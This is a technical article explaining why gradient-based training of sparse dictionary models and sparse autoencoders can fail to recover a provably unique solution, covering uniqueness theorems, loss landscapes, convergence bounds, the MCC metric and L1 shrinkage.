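# Why gradient-based training can miss a solution that theory says is unique

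## What an identifiability theorem promises and what training must add

A statistical problem is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one solution fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as the order of its parts. In classical statistics the solution is a set of parameters, but in machine learning it is more often a set of hidden components, such as the separate voices in a recording, the position and colour of an object in an image, or the concepts a language model combines in its internal activations. Researchers who treat these components as an explanation of the data need some assurance that a second analysis would not produce a different set that fits the data equally well.

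An identifiability theorem proves that a problem's solution is unique. It covers which solutions fit, not the procedure that searches for one. Most modern models are trained by gradient descent from a random starting point, on finite data and for a finite time. A training run recovers the true solution if it ends close to it, and it can fail to do so even when the theorem fully applies.

### The sparse model

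Both halves of the problem appear in sparse dictionary learning, a simple setting with the model Y = AX. Each column y of Y is one data point, a list of n numbers. The m columns of the dictionary A, called atoms, are directions in the n-dimensional data space. Each column x of X is a code, the list of weights that combine the atoms into one data point, so y = Ax. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its weights are nonzero. The learner is given only Y and must find both A and X. A complete dictionary is invertible and has as many atoms as the data have dimensions, while an overcomplete one has more atoms than dimensions.

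*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from language models. To predict the word "burglary", a model may add a direction for "muddy footprint" to a direction for "broken window". The sum is the data point the researcher can record. The two directions are atoms, and a dictionary for a real model would hold far more atoms than the activation has dimensions.

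Without sparsity the problem has no unique answer, because for any invertible m-by-m matrix M, replacing A by AM⁻¹ and X by MX leaves the product unchanged. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, since mixing the rows of X usually turns a code with few nonzero weights into one with many. It cannot exclude reordering the atoms, flipping their signs or rescaling them, as long as the weights change to match. For example, doubling an atom and halving its weight leaves the data unchanged. In symbols, Ax = (AD⁻¹Pᵀ)(PDx), where P is a permutation matrix and D is an invertible diagonal matrix. "Unique up to order, sign and scale" means that these are the only alternatives. They are harmless because each atom still lies along its original line.

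### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem requires the dictionary A to meet the spark condition at sparsity k, meaning that no two different k-sparse codes give the same data point. In symbols, if x₁ and x₂ are both k-sparse and Ax₁ = Ax₂, then x₁ = x₂. Equivalently, every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent.

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in a plane, and the third is the sum of the first two. With k = 1 the condition holds, since no two atoms lie along the same line. With k = 2 it fails, because one unit of the third atom gives the same point as one unit each of the first and second. A complete dictionary always satisfies the condition. An overcomplete one may not, but the restriction is mild, since random matrices of many kinds satisfy it with very high probability if n is large enough relative to k and the logarithm of m/k.

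The central result comes from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011). *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the following form. For any fixed k, there is a finite collection of k-sparse codes, very large by the theorem's own count, for which the following holds. If two dictionaries A and B both meet the spark condition, and B with k-sparse codes of its own reproduces exactly the data that A generates from the collection, then B = APD, which means that the dictionaries and their codes are the same up to order, sign and scale. The original version is slightly stronger, since only A has to meet the spark condition and B can be any matrix of the same size.

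The proof is short for k = 1, where every data point is a multiple of a single atom and observing each atom a₁, …, aₘ once is enough. Suppose a second dictionary also represents each observation with a single atom. Then each aᵢ equals some number cᵢ times one of the second dictionary's atoms. No cᵢ can be zero, because aᵢ would then be zero, which the spark condition rules out. Two atoms of A cannot be multiples of the same atom in the second dictionary, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the condition also rules out. The atoms therefore match one-to-one, and the second dictionary is a reordered and rescaled copy of A.

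The proof is harder for larger k. Data points that use the same k atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With enough points, one can show by counting that the rival dictionary must span each of these subspaces with k of its own atoms. Hillar and Sommer then intersect overlapping subspaces to go from groups of k atoms to groups of k − 1, and so on down to single atoms.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data and proves that uniqueness and stability under measurement error are typical of sparse dictionary learning.

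Both versions of the theorem depend on variety in the codes. If two features always occur together in the activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The data then determine only the plane that the two atoms span, and many other pairs of directions in that plane would reconstruct the activations equally well.

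The other large condition is that somebody has already found a sparse factorisation that fits. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee covers any sparsity-constrained algorithm that reconstructs the data. They leave open when such an algorithm converges, and note that the usual ones are non-convex.

### Gradient descent and the sparse autoencoder

Training searches for a solution by minimising a loss, a number that is larger the worse the parameters fit the data. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats. With parameters θ, loss L and step size η, one update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Most runs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. The random seed determines a run's random choices, most importantly its starting weights.

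A global minimiser is a point with the lowest possible loss. At a local minimum, no small step lowers the loss, and the minimum is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere. At a saddle point, the gradient is also zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent can leave a saddle point, though sometimes slowly, but it cannot leave a spurious local minimum by small downhill steps.

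If a loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, every local minimum is global and these distinctions hardly matter. Dictionary learning cannot have a convex loss because the theorem leaves the order and signs of the atoms undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless, but it gives a dictionary of ten unit-length atoms about 3.7 billion equivalent versions. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. But averaging a correct dictionary with a copy in which two atoms have swapped places turns both atoms into the same blend, which in general no longer fits the data. So the loss has to rise somewhere between the equivalent solutions. Whether it also has spurious minima depends on the problem.

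Many of the cases below concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the activations of larger ones to find interpretable features. An SAE has a one-layer encoder and a linear decoder. In its basic form the encoder computes a code f(y) = σ(Wy + b), where W is a weight matrix, b a vector of offsets and σ a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as ŷ = Bf(y) + c, with a second vector of offsets c. The columns of B are the learned dictionary. Each unit of the code, with its own column of B, is a latent. The loss is

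L(y) = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λS(f(y)),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for the uniqueness theorem to carry over to a TopK SAE. The codes must be k-sparse, which holds by construction. Reconstruction error must be close to zero on data that include the collection of codes the theorem requires. The encoder must also return the original code when given a data point built from it, and they prove that this implies the spark condition. Researchers can approximately check the reconstruction error and whether the encoder recovers codes, but they cannot tell from a finite sample whether the data include the required collection, because those codes belong to the hidden process that generated the data.

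### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable" in this literature. Both concern the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, which is averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. The model is statistically identifiable if any two of these minimisers yield the same representation, up to an agreed class of transformations and an error tolerance ε. It is structurally identifiable if every minimiser yields the representation that corresponds to the hidden variables behind the data, again up to the agreed transformations and ε. Structural identifiability is the stronger property because minimisers that all match the truth also match one another, but they can match one another without matching the truth.

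Both definitions concern minimisers, but a training run may end somewhere else. Comparing two runs therefore neither refutes nor establishes either kind of identifiability. If the runs disagree, one or both may have missed a minimiser, and if they agree, both may have stopped at the same point short of the minimum.

### Five questions for each case

Identifiability theory usually assumes infinite data and a model that has converged to the global optimum of its loss (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). It does not cover initialisation or speed of training. Together with the assumptions about the data, these omissions suggest five questions to ask when a training run fails to recover a solution that is unique in theory.

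1. Do the data meet the assumptions? The codes may be less sparse than the theorem requires, or two features may never occur apart.
2. Is the truth the minimiser of the loss actually used? Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers exact reconstruction with at most k active atoms. A loss with a penalty term is a different function, and its lowest point can lie elsewhere.
3. Does descent reach a global minimiser? It may end in a spurious local minimum, and whether it does can depend on the seed.
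4. Are there enough samples? Training minimises the average loss over a sample, and the minimiser of that average can differ from the minimiser of the expected loss.
5. Did training run long enough? A run that is still moving slowly can look finished.

A positive answer to the first question does not settle the other four. Chen and colleagues had to prove two separate theorems. One shows that the features in their statistical model are identifiable, and the other shows, under its own conditions, that a particular SAE training algorithm recovers them. The proof of the second follows the algorithm's updates step by step from a random start.

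### Comparing the loss at the truth with the loss after training

When the ground truth is known, as in synthetic experiments, the Optimization Verification test from *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) narrows the five questions considerably. Ng's example is a learning algorithm that lands a model helicopter less well than a human pilot. The test compares the two flights' scores under the algorithm's own reward function. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the problem is in the search. If it does not, the problem is in the reward function, and improving the search would not help.

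For a dictionary, one can compare the training loss at the true solution with the loss that training reached. If the loss after training is higher, training did not reach a global minimum. The true dictionary may not be a global minimiser either, since another dictionary could have an even lower loss. If the loss after training is lower, the true dictionary does not minimise the loss, and more steps or a better optimiser would not fix the problem. If the losses are equal and the dictionaries are not equivalent, this loss on these data cannot distinguish them.

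Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, compared a trained SAE with one built by hand from the true features. Their synthetic data had 50 true features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active in each data point, but both SAEs could use an average of only 5 latents per input. The trained SAE learned the wrong dictionary but reconstructed the data better, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the hand-built one. When too few latents are allowed, a latent that mixes in pieces of correlated features makes up for some of what the missing latents would have contributed.

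In a smaller experiment with five features, they started training at the true solution but limited the number of active latents to 1.8, below the data's average of 2, and training moved away from the true solution. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so this failure falls under the second question. In general, starting at the true solution is a useful check alongside the loss comparison. If the run stays there, the true solution is at least stable under training, and the next step is to investigate why random starts do not reach it.

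The loss at the truth depends on which encoder the researcher pairs with the true decoder, because an overcomplete dictionary may have no one-layer encoder that computes the true codes exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could avoid this problem because their true features were orthogonal. Sample size also affects the comparison between the truth and a trained solution. If the trained solution has lower loss on its training sample but higher loss on fresh data, it has overfit the sample, which falls under the fourth question rather than the second.

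A higher loss after training also does not show whether a run is stuck or slow. Ng warns in his Stanford lecture slides that it is often very hard to tell from the objective's curve whether an algorithm has converged. The direct check is to continue the run. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on a known dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. At one setting, doubling training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned atom only from 0.727 to 0.729. Short training is therefore an unlikely explanation for the missing features at this setting, though Plascencia does not extend the conclusion to the others.

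### Measuring recovery with the MCC

All of this requires a number for how close two dictionaries are. The usual choice is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For dictionaries A and B it takes the absolute cosine similarity between every atom of A and every atom of B, finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and averages the similarities of the matched pairs:

MCC(A, B) = (1/r) · max over matchings of Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖),

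where r is the number of atoms in the smaller dictionary. The matching takes care of order, the absolute value of sign, and the division by the lengths of scale. A score of 1 therefore means that the dictionaries are identical up to harmless changes, or, if their sizes differ, that the larger one contains such a copy of the smaller.

Suppose there are three true atoms at right angles and three learned atoms. The first learned atom matches the first true atom with similarity 1, and the second matches the second true atom at 0.9. The third learned atom is nearly a copy of the first true atom, at 0.98, and has a similarity of only 0.2 with the third true atom. Since the first true atom is already matched, the best matching pairs the third atoms at 0.2, and the MCC is (1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.70. Scoring each learned atom by its nearest true atom would give an average of 0.96 and hide the missing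 feature. Because the MCC is an average, it can't distinguish this run from one in which all three atoms match at 0.70, about 45 degrees off, and no true atom is recovered.

Studies of other kinds of model often compute the MCC from correlations between the learned codes and the true factors, rather than from angles between atoms. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested that version on representations built by hand, so that training error could not affect the results. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the score reached as high as 0.97 for representations that still mixed them. Having more latents than factors also inflated the score. Even random codes unrelated to the data score above zero, on the order of √(2 log m / N) for m latents and N samples, which is roughly 0.37 for 1,000 latents and 100 samples.

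A high MCC between two runs does not replace a high MCC between a run and the ground truth, because runs can agree on a wrong solution. Suppose the true atoms are two directions at right angles, and every run returns the two diagonals between them. The MCC between any two runs is 1, but the MCC between each run and the truth is 0.71. A loss whose only minimiser is the wrong solution would produce this pattern, and better optimisation would make the runs agree more closely without bringing them closer to the truth.

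Training runs can also disagree even when they recover the true features well. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for data with 80 true features. Its MCC with the truth was 0.95, but the MCC between runs was only 0.77. The comparison with the truth used only the best 80 latents, whereas the comparison between runs had to match all 160, including spare ones that differed from seed to seed. Nobody has the true dictionary for a real language model's activations, so only the comparison between runs is possible. Song and colleagues treat a high MCC between runs as evidence of approximate consistency, but caution that consistent features can still support plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

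## Complete dictionaries: gradient descent finds the unique answer

Theory comes closest to guaranteeing recovery when the dictionary is complete. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) constructs a loss whose local minima all lie next to true atoms. Later work proved that gradient descent from a random start quickly reaches one of these minima if the atoms are at right angles to each other. The loss comes from looking at the data matrix by rows instead of columns, and it does not measure reconstruction error.

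### Sparse rows in a known space

Each row of Y contains one measured coordinate across all p data points, and each row of X contains the weight of one atom across the same points. Since Y = AX, every row of Y is a weighted sum of the rows of X. A is invertible, so X = A⁻¹Y, and every row of X is also a weighted sum of the rows of Y. The two sets of rows therefore span the same space, which the learner can compute from Y alone. It must then find the rows of X within that space.

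Sparsity makes this possible. Suppose there are 10,000 data points and each atom is active in a tenth of them, independently of the others. Each row of X then has about 1,000 nonzero entries. A weighted sum of two rows is generally nonzero wherever either row is, in about 1,900 places. Well-chosen weights can cancel one overlapping entry, but with random real-valued codes the same weights almost never cancel a second. Sums of more rows allow a few more cancellations but cover many more places. Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that the rows of X are, with high probability, the n sparsest directions in the row space once p is on the order of n log n. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) starts from this result. Once the rows of X are known, A follows from a system of linear equations.

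### From counting nonzeros to a smooth loss on a sphere

Any vector in the row space has the form qᵀY, where q is a list of n weights. Finding the sparsest nonzero vector means minimising the number of nonzero entries in qᵀY. Gradient descent cannot use this count, which jumps between whole numbers and has no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values. But shrinking q can make the L1 norm arbitrarily small, so the scale of q has to be fixed.

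Spielman and colleagues set the largest entry of qᵀY to 1, which turns the problem into a series of linear programs. Their method works when each data point uses up to about √n atoms and provably fails slightly above that. Sun and colleagues instead fixed the length of q at 1, so that q moves on a sphere. This makes the problem nonconvex, but it allows each data point to use a constant fraction of the atoms. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, this raises the limit from 10 atoms per data point to about 30.

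A two-dimensional example shows why the sphere works. Let the two atoms be the coordinate axes, and let each data point use only one of them. For q = (cos t, sin t), the average absolute value of qᵀy is then proportional to

|cos t| + |sin t|.

This sum equals 1 on the axes, 1.366 at 30 degrees and 1.414 at 45 degrees. All points on the circle have the same length, and the sum is smallest when only one coordinate is nonzero. The four minima are the two atoms and their negatives. Descent ends at 0 degrees from any angle between 0 and 45, and at 90 degrees from any angle between 45 and 90. The point at 45 degrees is a maximum. It is an equal blend of two correct answers, which the loss has to penalise for the reasons given in the previous section.

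The curve has sharp corners at its minima. Sun and colleagues round them off by replacing |z| with

h(z) = μ log cosh(z/μ),

where μ is a small positive number. For z much smaller than μ this is close to the parabola z²/(2μ), and for z much larger it is close to |z| minus a constant. The loss is the average of h(qᵀy) over the data points, subject to q having length 1.

If A is orthogonal, meaning that its atoms have unit length and are at right angles, then the q that extracts a row of X is an atom. For other invertible dictionaries, Sun and colleagues first transform the data. Any A can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches. With enough data, YYᵀ is close to a multiple of AAᵀ, so multiplying Y by the inverse square root of YYᵀ cancels the stretching. The result is approximately UVᵀX up to scale, which is data from the orthogonal dictionary UVᵀ with the same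 codes X. The more unevenly A stretches space, the more data this step needs.

### What the theorem assumes

The codes follow the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. Each entry of X is independently nonzero with probability θ, the activity rate, and the nonzero values have a standard normal distribution.

Sun and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers A and X, up to order, sign and scale, for any invertible A and any θ between 0 and 1/3. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − O(p⁻⁶) if p exceeds a fixed polynomial in n, 1/θ, 1/μ and the condition number of A (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest). The smoothing parameter μ can be a constant times n^(−5/4). The part of the proof that describes the shape of the loss holds for θ up to 1/2.

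Some limit on θ is unavoidable. At θ = 1 the codes are Gaussian in every direction, so a rotated dictionary with rotated codes fits the data just as well. For other distributions, the atoms can remain identifiable even when they are no longer minima of the loss. Sun and colleagues plotted the infinite-data loss in three dimensions for nonzero weights spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. As the activity rate rose, the true atoms changed from minima into maxima.

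A short calculation for the fully dense case shows why. One such row has a mean absolute value of 0.25, while an equal blend of two, scaled to unit length, has 0.236, so minimising the loss favours the blend. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources, could still separate these rows in principle, so the failure here comes from the loss. In the same set of plots, sparse codes that were not independent still gave the favourable shape. Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that their method depends more on sparsity than on independence.

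### Three regions around each atom

Take an orthogonal dictionary and one of its atoms, and let w be the part of q perpendicular to that atom. The length ‖w‖ is the sine of the angle between q and the atom. Moving away from the atom, the loss passes through three regions, where c is a positive constant:

| Distance ‖w‖ from the atom | Shape of the loss | What it means for descent |
|---|---|---|
| up to μ/(4√2) | a bowl, with curvature of at least cθ/μ in every direction | there is one minimum, and descent settles in it |
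| from μ/(4√2) to 1/(20√5) | a slope of at least cθ, rising away from the atom | every step can move closer |
| from 1/(20√5) to √((4n−1)/(4n)) | a downward bend of at least cθ along the line through the atom | no point can be a local minimum |

The second region ends at ‖w‖ = 0.022, an angle of about 1.3 degrees, so nearly all of the sphere belongs to the third region. The circle example looks the same because its curve bends downward everywhere except at the corners.

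Neighbourhoods of this kind around the n atoms and their negatives cover the whole sphere, so the loss has exactly 2n local minima. With finite data, the loss can differ between these minima, but each lies close to an atom or its negative, within √2μ/16 for an orthogonal dictionary and within √2μ/7 for a general dictionary after it is transformed. A final linear program removes this small error.

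A landscape without spurious minima still has saddle points, and an algorithm has to get past them. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) uses a trust-region method. At each step, the method approximates the loss near the current point by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature, then moves to the quadratic's lowest point within a small radius. Because the quadratic includes curvature, the method can find a way down from a saddle point. It reaches a minimum from any start in a polynomial number of steps. This is a strong result, since finding even a local minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general.

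But the polynomial is large. With μ at n^(−5/4) and the largest radius the theorem allows, the bound grows roughly as the thirteenth power of n. Sun and colleagues call their estimate pessimistic. They also note that plain gradient descent is in general guaranteed only to reach a point of zero slope, which could be a saddle.

### One hundred random starts on photographs

An experiment with photographs motivated this work. Sun and colleagues cut greyscale images of 512 × 512 pixels into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and treated each patch as a vector of 64 numbers. For each image they searched for an orthogonal dictionary and codes that minimise

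λ‖X‖₁ + ½‖AX − Y‖²,

with λ = 2. Their algorithm alternates between two steps, each of which has an exact solution. With the dictionary fixed, it computes AᵀY and moves every entry towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With the codes fixed, it computes the orthogonal matrix that fits them best. They ran it 100 times per image from random orthogonal matrices, with at most 10,000 iterations per run.

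The published plots show one number for each run, the final value of ‖AᵀY‖₁. For each image, the 100 values differ by less than one part in 1,000. In the original report, Sun and colleagues wrote that the algorithm seemed always to produce "the same solution". In the main text of the later version, they wrote "the same optimal value". The plots support only the second claim, because two quite different dictionaries can have almost the same loss. Computing the MCC between the 100 dictionaries would have tested whether they were the same.

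It is also unclear whether image patches satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018) learned complete dictionaries for two images cut into patches in the same way. They measured the sparsity of each code by dividing its L1 norm by its L2 norm. In 64 dimensions, this ratio ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to 8, when all weights are equally large. The averages were 5.91 and 6.43, which they considered reasonably sparse.

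That reading looks generous. A vector of 64 independent Gaussian numbers, with no zeros, averages about 6.4 on this measure. Bernoulli-Gaussian codes at an activity rate of 1/3 average about 3.7. Histograms of the learned weights showed a sharp peak around zero, so the codes have some structure that this ratio does not capture. But the codes are far from the model in the theorem, and if different starting points do lead to the same dictionary on photographs, the theorem does not explain why.

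The image experiment doesn't use the trust-region method either. In *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022) later proved a guarantee for an algorithm closely related to the one in the experiment. This related algorithm sets small entries to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. For an orthogonal dictionary and an activity rate of at most 1/144, the error halves with every iteration, but the starting dictionary must be within a distance on the order of 1/log n of the true one, measured over all entries together. A random orthogonal matrix is typically about √(2n) away, or about 11 for n = 64, so the guarantee does not cover random starts such as those in the image experiment.

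### Why a landscape without bad minima can still be slow

Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, supplied the missing analysis of gradient descent. They began with a simplified loss,

f(q) = h(q₁) + h(q₂) + … + h(qₙ), with q of length 1.

This is the loss for codes with a single nonzero weight. In two dimensions, it becomes |cos t| + |sin t| as μ shrinks to zero. Its critical points, where the slope along the sphere is zero, are all the lists of n entries from −1, 0 and 1, except the all-zero list, rescaled to length 1.

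In three dimensions there are 3³ − 1 = 26 critical points. The six with one nonzero entry are minima, the twelve with two are saddles, and the eight with three are maxima. From the centre of a cube, the minima lie in the directions of the face centres, the saddles in the directions of the edge midpoints, and the maxima in the directions of the corners. In ten dimensions there are 59,048 critical points, of which 20 are minima, 1,024 are maxima and 58,004 are saddles.

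Every saddle has a set of starting points from which descent flows into it. For the saddle at (1, 1, 0)/√2, these are the points whose first two coordinates are equal, positive and larger in size than the third. They form an arc on the sphere, and a random start has zero probability of landing on it. Given unlimited time, descent therefore almost surely ends at a minimum.

Time is limited, though, and a run that starts close to the arc can pass close to the saddle, where the slope is nearly zero and each step is tiny. How often this happens depends on the shape of the loss along the whole path into the saddle. If the path runs along the floor of a valley, the sides push nearby runs towards the floor, so many arrive almost exactly at the saddle and take a long time to leave. If the path runs along a ridge, nearby runs slide off it long before they reach the saddle. Both landscapes can have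 no spurious minima and a downhill direction at every saddle. Gilboa and colleagues cite a 2017 construction by Du and colleagues in which gradient descent needs exponential time to get past such saddles.

The simplified dictionary loss has ridges. Let ζ be the fraction by which the largest coordinate of q exceeds the second largest in absolute value, so that coordinates of 0.6 and 0.5 give ζ = 0.2. All the paths into saddles lie where ζ = 0. Gilboa and colleagues prove that negative curvature across these paths makes ζ grow by at least a constant factor per descent step until the run is far from them. On the circle, for example, a step of size 0.1 near 45 degrees multiplies the distance from the diagonal by about 1.14, so a start ten times closer to the diagonal needs only about 17 more steps.

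### Convergence rates and failure probabilities

For the simplified loss, let r be the desired accuracy in every coordinate, η the step size and ζ₀ a cutoff between 0 and 1. Gradient descent from a uniformly random start comes within r of a minimum in fewer than

(C/η) · (√n/r² + log(1/ζ₀))

steps, with a failure probability of at most 2 log(n) ζ₀. C is a constant. The theorem requires η to be smaller than both μ/2 and a constant over n, μ to be smaller than a constant over √n log n, and r to be larger than μ log(1/μ).

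The failure probability is a bound on the share of the sphere where the initial lead is below ζ₀. For n = 100 and ζ₀ = 0.001, it is 0.9% and log(1/ζ₀) is 6.9. The practical benefit of the ridges is that cutting the failure probability by a factor of 100 raises this logarithm only to 11.5.

For the actual dictionary loss, with an orthogonal dictionary, Bernoulli-Gaussian codes and θ below 1/2, the number of steps needed to come within a constant multiple of s of a true atom is below

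(C/(ηθ)) · (1/s + n log(1/ζ₀)).

The failure probability is at most 2 log(n) ζ₀ + P + c/p⁶, where P accounts for the chance that a finite sample distorts the slopes too much. Here s must exceed μ/(4√2), and η must be below a constant times θs/(n log(np)). Reducing ζ₀ is now somewhat more demanding, because μ must be below a constant times √ζ₀/n^(5/4), and P also depends on ζ₀.

With the largest allowed step and a fixed accuracy s, the bound grows roughly as n², up to logarithms, far slower than the thirteenth power for the trust-region method. But the trust-region bound covers every starting point and convergence to the minimum itself, while the gradient descent bound excludes a small share of starting points and covers only reaching a neighbourhood of the atom.

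### One atom at a time

All of these results concern a single vector q, so one successful run finds one atom. Sun and colleagues find the rest by deflation. After recovering one row of X, they remove it from the search space and repeat the procedure in one dimension fewer. The alternative is to restart at random until every atom has been found. If each run is equally likely to find any of 64 atoms, this takes about 304 successful runs on average. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, trains all its atoms together through an encoder, and its loss can have spurious minima.

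The restart strategy is part of the guarantee that Bai and colleagues prove for the unsmoothed L1 loss, the average of |qᵀy| itself. This loss has no slope where qᵀy = 0, so they use subgradient descent, which at such a corner accepts any slope between those on its two sides. Their theorem has the following conditions:

- A is orthogonal, with n at least 3.
- The codes are Bernoulli-Gaussian, with θ between 1/n and 1/2.
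- The number of data points is at least a constant times n⁴θ⁻² log³ n.
- Step k has size k^(−3/8)/(100√n).
- The number of independent, uniformly random starts is at least a constant times n log n.

Under these conditions, the runs together recover every atom to any chosen accuracy with high probability. Each start has a probability of at least 1/2 of landing in a good region, and that region is equally likely to be centred on any of the atoms.

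With infinite data, this loss has no spurious minima and has the same critical points as the simplified loss of Gilboa and colleagues. With finite data, Bai and colleagues found what they call "suspicious local minimizers" near the saddles, so they claim only an "almost global" landscape, one that is benign on a constant share of the sphere. The guarantee for the full sphere exists only for the smoothed loss, so smoothing has a benefit beyond convenient derivatives.

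The unsmoothed result also does not extend to all complete dictionaries. Sun and colleagues treated a transformed dictionary as an orthogonal one with a small error, which works because a small error changes the smoothed slopes only slightly. Without smoothing, a tiny change in the data can flip a slope from −1 to 1 at a corner, so this argument fails. Bai and colleagues suggest that a direct analysis might avoid the problem.

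### Which overcomplete dictionaries keep a benign landscape

With more atoms than dimensions, the row-space argument fails at its first step, because the n rows of Y cannot span all m rows of X. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) search for the columns of A directly by maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of qᵀY, with q again of length 1.

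With infinite data, this amounts to maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the similarities ⟨aᵢ, q⟩ between q and the atoms. This sum is larger when q has one large similarity than when it has several middling ones. For two atoms at right angles, it is 1 at either atom and 0.5 halfway between them. In an overcomplete dictionary, when q is an atom, its similarities to the other atoms cannot all be zero, so the method needs them to be small.

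Write K = m/n for the degree of overcompleteness, and ν for the coherence, the largest absolute similarity between two different atoms. The theorem also contains a free constant ξ. Its conditions are these:

- The atoms have unit length and satisfy (n/m)AAᵀ = I, which means that together they cover all directions evenly. Such a dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame.
- The coherence ν is below 1/40.
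- The codes are Bernoulli-Gaussian, with θ between 1/m and 1/3.
- ξ is greater than 64.
- K is at most 3/(1 + 6ν + 6ξ^(3/5)ν^(2/5)) and at most ξ^(3/2)/8.
- The number of data points is at least a constant times θK⁴n⁶ log(θn/ν), and at least a constant times θK³ max(ν⁻², Kn²) n³ log(θn/ν).

Every critical point is then either a saddle with a direction of descent or a point whose similarity to some atom is at least 1 − 5ξ^(−3/2). For ξ close to 64, this lower bound is about 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The theorem therefore guarantees only approximate recovery, and it gives no convergence rate.

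Qu and colleagues summarise the bound on K as roughly 3, but the bound approaches 3 only as the coherence approaches zero. For K = 2 and ξ close to 64, the formula requires a coherence below about 0.000004. The Welch bound, a general lower limit on coherence, is 1/√(2n − 1) for a dictionary of 2n atoms in n dimensions, so n must be more than 30 billion. Even a dictionary with only one more atom than dimensions needs about 8,000 dimensions. The theorem shows that a benign overcomplete landscape can exist, but it does not cover dictionaries of a practical size.

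The experiments are much more encouraging. Qu and colleagues ran the search on the infinite-data loss 12 times for each combination of m and n, using random starts. They counted a run as successful if its result had a similarity above 0.95 with some atom. The search succeeded up to about m = n², which would be 4,096 atoms for n = 64. In a separate test with finite data and n = 64, about m log m independent runs were enough to recover the whole dictionary.

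Qu and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for convolutional dictionaries, whose atoms are shifted copies of a few short filters. After a transformation like the one for complete dictionaries, these atoms cover all directions evenly but need not have equal lengths, and Qu and colleagues cannot rule out spurious minima on part of the sphere. They therefore start descent from a randomly chosen transformed data point. If the codes are sparse enough, this point lies with high probability in the region where they can rule out spurious minima, and descent stays there.

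For ordinary overcomplete dictionaries between the proven range and m = n², Qu and colleagues conjecture that either spurious minima exist but descent from a random start happens to avoid them, or there are none. They favour the second possibility because they believe the weak point is their bound on the region far from the atoms.

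## The L1 penalty: the best score does not belong to the true dictionary

The losses in the previous section had their minima at or near true atoms, under the right assumptions about the codes. Until 2024, sparse autoencoders usually made their codes sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the codes' absolute values to the reconstruction error. With this penalty, however, the true dictionary and its true codes do not in general have the lowest loss. The codes that minimize the loss are too small, and when features often occur together, the atoms that minimize it can also point in the wrong directions.

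### Why the codes shrink

Take a latent whose atom has length 1 and already points in the right direction, and a data point that contains x units of that atom and nothing else. If the latent outputs z, the loss is

(x − z)² + λz, with z at least 0.

The slope with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is 0, so the minimiser is

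z = max(x − λ/2, 0).

With x = 1 and λ = 0.5, this gives z = 0.75, with a loss of 0.0625 + 0.375 = 0.4375. The true value z = 1 has no reconstruction error but has a penalty of 0.5, so its loss is higher. This happens for every positive λ, because lowering z from its true value by a small amount δ reduces the penalty by λδ and adds only δ² to the error. Statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty.

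The calculation assumes atoms of fixed length. Otherwise a model could halve the penalty simply by halving its codes and doubling its atoms.

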